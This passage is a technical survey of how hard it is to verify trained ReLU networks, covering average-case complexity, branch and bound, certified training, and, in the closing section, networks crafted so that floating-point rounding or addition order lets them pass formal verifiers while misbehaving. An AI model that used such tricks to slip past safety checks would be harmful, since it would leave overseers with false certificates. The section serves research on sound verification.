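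The noise is also small. Small noise strengthens a positive result, such as the one for the simplex method, because the adversary's instance stays almost intact, but it weakens a hardness result. A level of 2⁻¹¹ changes weights of around ⅓ to 1 by roughly a tenth of a percent. Soltanalian calls this constant conservative, and his block experiments suggest that verdicts can withstand much more noise, but his accounting stops working at about σ = 0.0009. The noise has the same absolute size for every parameter, so its severity depends on the scale of the weights. If it swamped the original weights, the question would instead be how hard random networks are to verify.

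The theorem is also limited because it adds noise only to connections the network already has, and each hidden neuron has at most three inputs. Layers in trained networks often connect every neuron to every input. If noise also created the missing connections, each neuron would receive small contributions from all n inputs, and the proof would no longer cover a fixed noise level, which is the most striking part of the theorem. The proof would still cover noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the problem would still not have polynomial smoothed complexity.

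Smoothed analysis has a mixed record of explaining practical performance, even where its bounds are favourable. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are non-zero, while Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. The theory also predicts that noisier data should help the simplex method, but solver manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible. Real entries can also depend on one another, and independent noise destroys those dependencies. In one standard test problem, changing the entries of a constraint by 0.1% makes the original solution violate it by 150% on average. If a favourable smoothed bound fits real linear programs this loosely, an unfavourable one is weak evidence about trained networks, whose weights also depend on one another.

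The result comes from a technical report by a single author. Soltanalian acknowledges feedback from Vincent Froese, who has studied the hardness of shallow networks, and says he used large language models substantially to explore and audit the proof, design experiments and draft the text. No rebuttal seems to have appeared by early October 2026. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, from September, discusses the theorem as related work and accepts its conclusion without checking the proof. The risk of a hidden error is lower than for most new hardness results because the argument is short. Readers can check the identity for the maximum by hand, and the rest combines Håstad's theorem with standard facts about Gaussian sums.

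## What "models that ordinary training produces" could mean

Whether trained networks are easier to verify than constructed ones depends partly on how we define a trained network. A loose definition would include every constructed network, while a very tight one would cover only a handful of existing networks. Soltanalian's networks stay hard to verify after small random changes to their weights, but whether training ever ends near one of them depends on the initial weights and the training data.

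### Training as a sampler

A training run executes a program that takes an architecture, a data set, hyperparameters such as the step size and the number of steps, and a random seed, a number that determines all of the program's random choices. The program returns a list of weights. If the seed is chosen at random and everything else is fixed, the resulting network is also random, so a training procedure defines a probability distribution over networks.

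A lookup table can handle any finite collection of networks, so complexity theory needs a training recipe with a size parameter n that sets the width, depth, amount of data and number of steps. The recipe then gives a distribution over networks for each n. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) calls a family of distributions samplable if a randomised program can draw from the nth distribution in time polynomial in n. Training meets this definition if an efficient program can supply the data and the number of steps grows only polynomially. Photographs and text come from the world instead of a program, but Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that any distribution found in nature should be samplable.

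The recipe must also produce a specification, because a specification alone can encode a formula. For example, the recipe could train an image classifier, pick a random test image and require local robustness within a fixed radius of that image.

### Reachable, likely and promised

If the phrase covers every network that some training run could reach, it includes networks that training would almost never produce. For example, in a model with a single weight w, a loss of w²/2 and a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9, so 100 steps shrink it to about 0.000027 of its starting value. A weight drawn from a standard Gaussian can start near any number, so it can also finish near any number. But to finish near 1, it would have to start near 37,600, and the probability of a starting value that large is below e^(−700,000,000).

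The same is true of gradient descent on any loss whose slope changes at a bounded rate, if the steps are small enough, because one can run each step backwards from any weights. Every network is therefore reachable, including those that encode formulas, so a guarantee for all reachable networks must again cover the worst case over all networks. The losses of ReLU networks have kinks, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. On a real computer, the reachable set is finite. With a 32-bit seed and everything else fixed, it has at most about 4.3 billion members, but there may be no way to describe them except by running the training program on every seed.

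Using the distribution itself avoids this problem, because extremely unlikely networks barely count. The verifier is then guaranteed to succeed on all but a fraction δ of training runs. This does not guarantee success on any particular network, and the guarantee no longer applies if the data or the architecture changes, since that changes the distribution.

A third option is to ignore how the network arose and assume that it has some helpful structure. Complexity theorists call such an assumption a promise. The algorithm must be right on every instance that meets the condition and may do anything on the rest. Suppose the promise is that at most 20 ReLU neurons can switch on or off within the allowed inputs, and that fast bounds can prove the others don't switch. The verifier then has to check at most 2²⁰ activation patterns, or about a million, with one linear program each, however large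 the network is. It can also test whether the promise holds and return "unknown" if it doesn't, so it would be safe to use on a network from an untrusted source.

We can't conclude anything about training from a promise like this until someone shows that trained networks usually meet it. A proof that they meet it with probability at least 1 − δ over the seed would turn the promise into a guarantee about the distribution of trained networks.

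### Efficient on average

Average-case complexity makes the guarantee about the distribution exact. The obvious requirement, that the expected running time be polynomial, can count the same algorithm as efficient on one machine and inefficient on another. Bogdanov and Trevisan illustrate this with an algorithm that takes about n² steps on most n-bit inputs but 2^(n/2) steps on 2^(n/2) of them. The slow inputs are so rare that they add only 1 to the average. On a machine that needs the square of the time, they take 2ⁿ steps each and add 2^(n/2). By contrast, requiring a polynomial median running time is too weak, because an algorithm can meet that requirement and still fail on a third of its inputs.

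Leonid Levin's definition from 1986 requires slow inputs to be rare in proportion to how slow they are. In an equivalent form, if T(x) is the running time on input x, there must be a polynomial p and some ε > 0 such that

Pr[ T(x) ≥ t ] ≤ p(n)/t^ε for every n and t.

Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that meeting Levin's definition is equivalent to having an errorless heuristic scheme. This is an algorithm that takes δ as an extra input, never gives a wrong answer, returns "unknown" with probability at most δ, and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. Stopping an algorithm that meets Levin's definition after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps gives such a scheme. Conversely, running a scheme with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until it answers gives an algorithm that meets Levin's definition.

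This is the cautious relaxation of the model quantifier described earlier, but reducing the share of "unknown" verdicts makes the verifier slower. If the time grows like the square of n/δ, cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% makes the verifier 100 times slower.

A heuristic that is allowed to err can be much easier to find than one that isn't. Lecture notes from the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023) give the example of random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and m clauses. The expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, this is about 10⁻⁴⁷, so a program that prints "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is almost certainly right. An errorless heuristic would have to be sure that a formula is unsatisfiable before saying so, and nobody knows a fast one when m lies between 6n and roughly n^1.5. In 2008, Feige, Kim and Ofek found that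 an efficient program can confirm that most formulas are unsatisfiable once m exceeds about n^1.4, if it is given a suitable short certificate.

The gadgets from the basic hardness proof turn these formulas into networks. Nearly all of these networks are safe, but nobody knows a fast way to prove most of them safe.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Theorists don't know whether any samplable distribution makes an NP problem hard. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sorts the possibilities into five imaginary worlds. Some contain one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel, requires one-way functions and perhaps more.

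| World | What is true there | Verifying randomly drawn ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Fast for every network |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Fast on average for every efficient training procedure |
| Pessiland | Some samplable distributions are hard, but one-way functions do not exist | Slow for some samplers |
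| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Slow for some samplers, including some that know the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | As in Minicrypt |

The conclusions for the last three worlds follow from NP-hardness. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that if any NP problem is hard on a samplable distribution, then every NP-hard problem is hard on some samplable distribution, though that distribution may be very unnatural. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world because the standard public-key systems appeared secure.

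In Heuristica, trained networks would be easy to verify simply because training is efficient. But the verifier's running time could depend on how long the network took to produce. Impagliazzo describes a chain of mathematical problems in which solving each one leads to the next, and time adds up in the same way for a developer who retrains a network on every counterexample that a verifier finds. If each check takes twice as long as all the work that led to the network, every round triples the total time. After ten rounds, the total is 59,049 times as long as the first training run.

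In Pessiland, anyone could usually work back from the output of an efficient process to random choices that would have produced it. For most networks, a verifier that knew the data and the program could then use the weights to find a suitable seed and replay the training run, so the training record would add little. If one-way functions exist, the record may contain information that nobody can recover from the weights.

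The NP-hardness of verifying arbitrary ReLU networks does not rule out Heuristica. Researchers would like to prove that P ≠ NP implies the existence of a hard samplable distribution, but Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that reductions whose queries are all fixed in advance cannot prove this unless some widely believed conjectures are false.

Requiring the distribution to be samplable does exclude some distributions, however. Levin, and later Li and Vitányi, found a distribution on which even a heuristic that rarely errs would yield a fast worst-case algorithm. It gives high probability to inputs with short descriptions, and "the first n-bit input on which this heuristic fails" is a short description. Probably no efficient program can sample from this distribution.

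### A sampler of hard networks

If one-way functions exist, we can write down a sampler whose networks are hard to verify. Håstad and colleagues proved that a one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function G whose output looks random to every efficient program. Suppose G stretches n random bits to 2n bits. The sampler works as follows:

1. Flip a coin.
2. On heads, pick a random n-bit string s and let y = G(s). On tails, let y be a random string of 2n bits.
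3. Write down a ReLU network that computes G on its input and compares the result with y. The specification forbids a match.

The "not", "or" and "bool" gadgets are enough to build such a network. If the coin lands heads, s is a bad input, so the right verdict is "violated". If it lands tails, the network is unsafe with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, because G can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings.

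A fast verifier that judged 99% of these networks correctly would therefore distinguish the outputs of G from random strings, which no efficient program can do. Even if it is allowed to err, a fast verifier can do hardly better than a coin flip. Bogdanov and Trevisan use almost the same question, whether y is an output of G, to show that one-way functions cannot exist if NP problems are easy on average.

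A verifier given the result of the sampler's coin flip would almost always return the right verdict, and on heads it could confirm the verdict by running the network on s. The sampler does no training, but it shows that coming from an efficient random process does not by itself make a network easy to verify. An argument that trained networks are easy to verify must therefore use a more specific property of training, unless it assumes that one-way functions do not exist.

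### Random networks as hash functions

The networks in that sampler are elaborate, but very simple random networks may also hide things. A collision-resistant hash function shortens its input, which means that many pairs of inputs must share an output, yet no efficient program can find such a pair. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes building one from a single-layer network. The function takes the network's N weights, each 1 or −1, as its input and returns the labels that the network gives to P fixed random data points. With 1,000 weights and 800 data points, an average of 2²⁰⁰ weight settings share each possible labelling.

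The activation function is a square wave, which keeps switching between 1 and −1 as its input grows. When it switches fast enough, the collisions have an "overlap gap", meaning that sets of them never lie at certain intermediate distances from one another. This gap defeats algorithms whose output changes only slightly when their input does, and Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that it defeats every efficient algorithm. The argument does not cover collisions between nearly identical weight settings, so they add an error-correcting code that removes those. Both attacks they tried stopped finding collisions before the number of data points reached the predicted hard region.

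A companion preprint, *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026), contains a proof for a randomised activation function that oscillates without a fixed period. The proof covers only online algorithms, which build their answer step by step as the data arrive.

If we treat the random data as weights and the 1s and −1s as an input, the task becomes finding two inputs for which a random network gives the same output. This combines an average case over models with a worst case over inputs, since the searcher may pick any pair. But such collisions must exist, because there are fewer outputs than inputs. A verifier that had to decide whether two inputs share an output could therefore return "violated" at once, and only the counterexample would be hard to find. In ordinary verification, we don't know in advance whether a bad input exists. The proposed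 hash functions also have no ReLUs and aren't trained, so they give only indirect evidence about trained networks.

### What a designed start can do

Gradient descent restricts the final network very little if someone may design the starting weights. The simplest trick is to start from a constructed network and supply data it already fits perfectly. The loss is then at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and training does not change the weights.

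Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a much stronger result, in which the starting weights do not contain the answer. If an efficient program can learn a type of task from examples, then some network of polynomial size, with specially chosen starting weights, learns the same tasks almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The updates to the weights carry out the steps of the program. Choosing the starting weights does not require knowing which function the examples will come from, and the same weights can work for every task that is learnable within a fixed polynomial budget. The result still holds when every update contains a small amount of noise.

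It fails for noisy gradient descent that averages over all examples at once. Abbe and Sandon's main example is parity, where the label says whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of the input bits is odd. A program can find the subset by solving linear equations. But any two different parities agree on half of all inputs, so the averaged gradient carries almost no information about which one is correct. With 1,000 input bits, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps and tiny noise, averaged gradient descent does essentially no better than guessing, whatever its starting weights, provided the step size and the individual gradients are not astronomically large.

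Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning program with gradient descent in this way. They conclude that nobody can prove limits on deep learning without adding constraints. Claims about the networks it produces need constraints too. "Ordinary" training must at least start from independent random weights on a usual scale and use a standard architecture, since a designer could hide gadgets in a special pattern of connections. The data must also come from a stated source not chosen to write a program into the weights.

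### Fine-tuning, ciphers and unusual seeds

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, so it doesn't start from random weights. If the developer also ran the earlier training, the whole process still begins with random weights and counts as one sampler. If the original weights came from an unknown source, only the fine-tuning is ordinary training. The starting weights are then as unrestricted as Abbe and Sandon's, and the supplier may have chosen them to defeat the check.

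Some tasks are themselves cryptographic. According to the University of Ottawa notes, no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function from examples, even if it picks the inputs. Training on the inputs and outputs of a good cipher with a secret key should therefore not produce a network that computes the cipher. But a cipher is a sequence of simple steps, many of which depend on only a few bits, and gradient descent might learn them one by one from data that showed every intermediate result. A network that learned all the steps exactly could be as hard to verify as the networks built around G, even with an ordinary initialization and architecture. A claim about verifying models that ordinary training produces has to exclude such data or allow that the verifier may fail on networks trained on it.

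A guarantee about the distribution allows failure on a few unusual seeds. Suppose the verifier returns "unknown" for one training run in a million. If a developer trains 100 networks and keeps the most accurate, any given network becomes at most 100 times as likely to be the result, so the risk of an "unknown" rises to at most 1 in 10,000. Levin's theory puts a similar limit on reductions, which may raise the probability of an instance by at most a polynomial factor. But someone who searches a billion seeds for failures will find about a thousand.

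### The precedent of SAT solvers

SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, show that instances can be easy in practice before anyone has defined the class they belong to. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software. The solvers often handle formulas with millions of variables, although they can fail on much smaller random or cryptographic formulas. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the structure of industrial formulas, which may, for example, split into loosely connected parts, but they have not agreed on one.

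Bogdanov and Trevisan suggest that an NP-hard problem may seem easy in practice because hard instances are too difficult to generate. This explanation fits Heuristica but fits SAT badly, because random formulas that seem hard are easy to generate. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra, 2012) surveys theorems showing that heuristics for NP-hard problems cannot reach many desirable levels of success without very unlikely consequences for complexity theory. Those theorems concern success over all possible inputs, so a solver could still succeed on nearly everything engineers give it.

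Users can trust a SAT solver without knowing why it is fast, because many solvers write out a proof when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable, and a separate program can check the proof. A verifier that was never wrong would be just as usable on trained networks, even if nobody could explain its speed. But SAT solvers are weaker evidence that such a verifier will be fast. Formulas from chip design may be easy partly because engineers design chips in modules they understand, whereas nobody designs the weights of a trained network.

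## What training does to the cost of verification

Ordinary training can make verification easier only if it reduces the work verifiers do. The strongest complete verifiers spend most of their time splitting a problem into cases. The number of cases depends on how many ReLU neurons are on for some allowed inputs and off for others, and on how loosely the verifier bounds the network's output.

### Branch and bound

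Branch and bound is a general method for optimisation problems. As *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) sets it out, the program picks a part of the input region, splits it, bounds the output on each piece and discards the pieces that the bounds settle. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that several earlier verifiers are special cases of it. For a ReLU network with a limit on its output, the steps are:

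1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's weighted sum over the allowed inputs.
2. Mark each neuron whose lower bound is negative and whose upper bound is positive. These neurons are unstable, meaning that the bounds do not settle whether they are on or off. The others are stable and already act as linear functions.
3. Replace each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities that all its true input-output pairs satisfy.
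4. Find the largest output that the inequalities allow. If it is within the limit, the property holds.
5. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs. If none of them is a counterexample, pick an unstable neuron and repeat the steps twice, once with the neuron on and once with it off.

Splitting makes the method complete, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, only a linear program remains.

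The earlier two-neuron network shows each step. It has a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = a + b, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable, and interval bounds alone give only y ≤ 2, as before.

The inequalities in step 3 do better. Suppose an unstable neuron has a weighted sum s between l and u, and an output v. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes how a verifier uses these two bounds to build a linear relaxation. The usual one is

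v ≥ 0, v ≥ s, v ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of v against s, these inequalities enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. In the example they give a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ x₁ + ½, which is at most 1.5, so proving a limit of 1.5 needs no splitting.

If the limit is 1.2, the verifier has to split:

| Case | Bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.5 | Split on a |
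| a off | 1 | Discard |
| a on | 1.5 | Split on b |
| a on, b off | 1 | Discard |
| a on, b on | 1 | Discard |

Computing five bounds is no better than checking the four activation patterns directly. The method saves work in larger networks, because discarding a case also discards every pattern inside it. With 50 unstable neurons, a case that the verifier discards after five splits covers 2⁴⁵ patterns.

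With k unstable neurons, the search ends in at most 2ᵏ cases. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues describe the number of neurons that a solver must branch over as the critical bottleneck for exact verification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). A specification with less slack can also take more work to verify. The same network needed one bound for a limit of 1.5 and five for a limit of 1.2.

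### The convex relaxation barrier

Better bounds would mean fewer splits, but relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds can get. The triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains all the input-output pairs of one ReLU between two given bounds, yet it allowed y = 1.5 in the example, where the true maximum is 1. The relaxed problem reaches 1.5 at the input (1, 0) by setting a to 1 and b to ½, although the true value of b there is 0.

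Fast verifiers often use a relaxation looser than the triangle, so a slower verifier with a tighter relaxation might have proved much more. Salman, Yang and colleagues tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They used over 22 CPU-years to compute exact solutions to the tightest relaxation of this kind for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR), some trained normally and some trained for robustness. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the robustness that the networks showed under attack.

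The barrier suggests that on many trained networks a complete verifier would still have to search even if it improved its bounds on single neurons. It does not apply to methods that split cases or relax several neurons together, both of which take more time.

### Activation regions before and after training

Training could still help by keeping the number of activation patterns small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) counted how many linear regions a straight line crosses in networks learning MNIST. Before training, a line through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. The count dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small constant factor of its starting value.

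Specially chosen weights can produce far more regions. A network with 3n + 4 neurons can compute a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 neurons are enough for about a million teeth. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases destroys much of this structure.

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in planes. A network with 96 neurons started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) conceivable patterns. They then trained it to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. Extra regions should help with this task, but the count rose only by a small factor. They argue that a neuron creates many regions only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times, which takes large or closely coordinated weights. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*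 (2023) got 2ᵈ regions from networks four neurons wide and d layers deep by building the regions into the initial parameters, because gradient descent has difficulty creating new ones.

These results distinguish trained networks from some extreme constructions, but they don't show that verification is fast. A verifier has to cover a box with as many dimensions as the network has inputs, not just a line or a plane. For N neurons and d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of regions per unit of volume by (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on the network's gradients and biases. Nothing guarantees that T stays small during training. As with a single layer, the bound is no better than 2ᴺ when there are fewer neurons than inputs, for example 96 neurons and MNIST's 784 pixels. With 10,000 neurons and T = 1, the bound is about 10¹²⁰⁵, which is far below 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰) but still too many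 regions for any computer to check one by one.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that the linear regions become denser around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and sparser around data points farther away. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) found in similar experiments that a late drop in the number of regions near the data goes with better resistance to attack. They also prove that the density of regions around the data limits how much the network's output can vary there.

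Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, measured the shift in networks that classify breast tumours from 30 features. They counted how often neurons switch along a straight line between two cases. In networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, training changed the counts as follows:

| Line between | Average change in switches |
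|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% |

The effect was stronger in later layers. In networks with three hidden layers, switches between malignant cases fell by 7.7% in the first layer and 48.5% in the third. The study used only one small data set, but the pattern held across ten splits of the data, with five random starts for each.

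If the same pattern holds elsewhere, ordinary training makes local robustness easier to check around typical examples and harder to check near the decision boundary. But a reduction of this size still leaves a lot to check. If training cut the number of unstable neurons in a box from 100 to 76, the upper limit on the number of cases would fall by a factor of about 17 million, to about 7.6 × 10²².

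### The size of the input region

The size of the box can matter more than the way the network was trained. A neuron in the first layer whose weighted sum is s₀ at the centre of a box of radius ε is unstable exactly when

|s₀| < ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

where the wᵢ are its weights. In the two-neuron network, both sums are −0.3 at the input (0.2, 0.5), and each neuron's weights have absolute values adding up to 2. Both neurons are therefore stable until ε exceeds 0.15. In deeper layers, interval bounds overestimate the range of each sum, so a verifier may also mark neurons that never switch.

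A neuron with many inputs has a large sum of absolute weights. For example, a first-layer neuron might have 784 inputs, no bias and random starting weights with the usual variance, 2/784. If the image's root-mean-square brightness is ⅓ and we ignore the limits on pixel brightness, the neuron is unstable with a probability of about 5% for ε = 0.001 and 50% for ε = 0.01, and is almost certainly unstable for ε = 0.1. Gowal and colleagues used radii from 0.1 to 0.4 in their main MNIST comparisons.

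Hanin and Rolnick found that during training, the average distance from a random point to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, this average is at most about 0.0015, so a box of radius 0.1 extends more than 60 times as far.

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) verified an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on 82% of sampled images at a radius of 0.001, 13% at 0.004 and none at 0.008. These figures deserve little weight, because for some of their MNIST networks the verified share rises with the radius, which should not happen when a proof for a large box also covers every smaller box inside it. A low share can also mean that the network is fragile, not that the verifier ran out of time.

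Some large boxes are easy to decide because the network is fragile. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues found that a standard attack raised the error rate from 0.65% to 27.72% at a radius of 0.1, and to 99.57% at 0.2. A verifier could therefore return "violated" for nearly every image at 0.2 as soon as the attack finished. At 0.1, the attack left most images undecided, and Gowal and colleagues could not verify the network beyond trivial bounds within their time limits. Instances are slow when the box is large enough for many neurons to switch but contains no counterexample that an attack can find.

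### Certified training

Certified training deals with the problem by changing the network instead of the verifier. Interval bound propagation, the version that Gowal and colleagues studied, computes an interval for every neuron at each training step. If the inputs to a layer have centres μ and radii r, the weighted sums have

centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. At the output, the program assumes the worst combination, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The training loss is

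L = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. The program then lowers κ, typically to ½, and slowly raises ε to the target radius. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The second term rewards narrow intervals. Gradient descent can lower it by shrinking weights that widen the intervals, or by moving a neuron's sum far enough below zero that the neuron is off throughout the box and outputs an interval of width zero. Both changes tend to leave fewer unstable neurons. Gowal and colleagues also describe a more direct method by Xiao and colleagues, which adds to the loss a penalty for unstable neurons.

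After this training, the crude interval bounds come close to what an exact solver can prove. The comparison below gives the verified error, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which the verifier has no proof of robustness:

| Data and radius | Interval bounds only | Exact solver with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
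| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

Training networks to be easier to verify also makes them less accurate, slightly on easy tasks and much more on hard ones. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the error on unaltered images rose from 0.65% with ordinary training to 1.06%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that error rose from 48.84% to 84.04% at a radius of only 1/255, and the verified error was 93.87%.

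Those figures date from 2018, and newer methods try to give up less accuracy. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) describes one called SABR, which finds an adversarial example and computes bounds over only a small box around it instead of the whole region. The loss is therefore not a guaranteed bound for the whole region, so a verifier still has to check the trained network. Durand also notes that bounds tend to be imprecise for networks trained without a robustness goal.

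### Finding one easy network

The success of certified training does not contradict the hardness proofs, because the developer needs only one network that is accurate enough and that the verifier can prove safe. The developer can change the loss or the architecture until they find one. To meet the relaxed demand, a verifier must instead decide most of the networks that ordinary training produces, which nobody has selected for being easy to verify.

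Certified training therefore shows that gradient descent can find networks that are easy to verify when the loss rewards ease of verification, but it gives no evidence that gradient descent finds them otherwise. If anything, the MNIST results suggest that it doesn't, because the exact solver that handled the certified networks made no useful progress on the ordinarily trained network at a radius of 0.1.

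Certified training may be enough for a developer who controls training, knows the specification in advance and accepts the loss of accuracy. But Gowal and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network trained against one verification method's bounds may be verifiable only with that method. Someone who receives a finished network can't use certified training without replacing the network.

### When no network of a given size is stable

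Certified training can also fail because the chosen architecture contains no suitable network. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove a theorem of this kind about ReLU networks that sort points in a d-dimensional cube into two classes, with d at least 2. For infinitely many classification functions and any ε > 0, there are data distributions with the following property. Fix the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and draw enough training and validation points independently. Then, with probability above 1 − p, three things are true:

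- Some network of the fixed size fits all the training data perfectly and also labels every validation point correctly.
- For every network of that size, there are at least q points in the combined data that a single shift, smaller than ε and affecting at most two coordinates, moves to places where the network is wrong.
- A network of some other size labels all the data correctly and stays correct in a small box around each point.

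"Enough" means that the number of training and validation points together is at least

C × max{ p⁻³, q^(3/2) [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯]^(3/2) },

where C is a constant and N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. The product in square brackets is also an upper limit on the number of linear pieces that such a network can have along a line, which suggests why more data eventually defeats any fixed size.

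Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stable, accurate networks exist but that deep learning does not find them, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports. The instability affects every network of the fixed size, including any whose weights were set by hand, so gradient descent is not the cause. Adversarial or certified training within the same architecture could not remove it either. To remove it, a developer would have to let the architecture grow with the data.

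The theorem also guarantees the alternative network's stability only for very small boxes, of radius (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the size of the larger of the training and validation sets divided by p. With a million training points, a smaller validation set, p = 0.05 and C = 1, the radius is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for inputs of normal size.

The theorem does not bound how long verification takes. Most modern networks also fall outside its conditions, because the data it requires grows fast with depth. With C = 1 and q = 1, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons requires about a million data points, but one with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons requires about 10⁴⁵.

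## When someone chooses the network to defeat the check

Certified training produces a network suited to the verifier, but someone who supplies a network to others can choose one that defeats the verifier. If an opponent controls the weights, we can't assume that only networks we train ourselves need checking. That assumption may also fail if the opponent controls only some of the data or the random numbers used in training.

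A verifier that may answer "unknown" is safe to use on a hostile supplier's network only if its other verdicts are always right about the program that actually runs. Most verifiers reason about a network in exact arithmetic, but the running program rounds its results.

### Exact proofs and rounded programs

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) considers two opponents. One can choose only the inputs to a network that someone else trained. The other can also choose the network's architecture and weights, for example when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from outside.

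Even the weaker opponent can obtain false certificates. Jia and Rinard trained image classifiers to resist attacks and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on mixed-integer programming. They then searched for images that MIPVerify could prove robust only by a tiny margin. Such images always exist if the network is robust at some image and does not give every image the same label. The worst-case margin is positive at the robust image and negative at an image with another label, and it changes continuously, so it takes every small positive value somewhere between them. Near the images they found, rounding errors in the running network were enough to change the label. Jia and Rinard found false certificates for each of five ways of computing convolutional layers in the PyTorch library.

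Requiring a margin larger than an ordinary network's rounding error does not protect a verifier against someone who chooses the network, because they can pick weights that make rounding errors large. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. Jia and Rinard also chose a network that made CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, return a wrong result. They conclude that verifiers must model rounding accurately or conservatively, and that adjusting tolerances case by case cannot solve the problem.

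Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network to exploit numerical errors in the verifier's calculations. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, their attack targets the optimisation solvers that some verifiers use, so it does not affect verifiers that only propagate bounds.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity target the difference between the network in exact arithmetic and the network as it actually runs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not remove this difference. A floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed at once. On some systems, the order can even vary from run to run.

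They altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depends on the number format or on the order of addition. One altered network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The trigger is a property of the computer, so no choice of test images would reveal the problem on the wrong machine. They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. "Caught" means that the verifier certified none of the images:

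| Verifier | Number format | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Zombori and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, 32-bit | missed | caught | missed | missed | not tested |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit, on CPU and on GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
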